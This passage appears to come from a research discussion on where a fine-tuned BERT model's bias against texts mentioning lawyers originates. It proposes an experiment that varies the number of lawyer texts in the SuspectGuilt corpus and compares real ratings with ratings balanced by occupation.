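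The lawyer example is closest to the comment task, because the model judges a text and a word in the text names the group. But the rated corpus is likely to be much smaller. SuspectGuilt has 1,821 stories, compared with almost 130,000 comments. If the corpus has a fair number of lawyer texts and their ratings are clearly lower than the others', the task data alone could produce the gap. If it has almost no lawyers, the case resembles the comment task after the removal, where the pretrained model kept its bias.

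Between these extremes, a tester could train the model with 0, 10, 30 and 100 lawyer texts, once with the real ratings and once with ratings balanced by occupation. If the gap is already present with no lawyer texts and shrinks only as texts with balanced ratings are added, that would suggest it comes from BERT. If it starts near zero and grows only with the real ratings, that would suggest it comes from the task data, though not necessarily from the readers.
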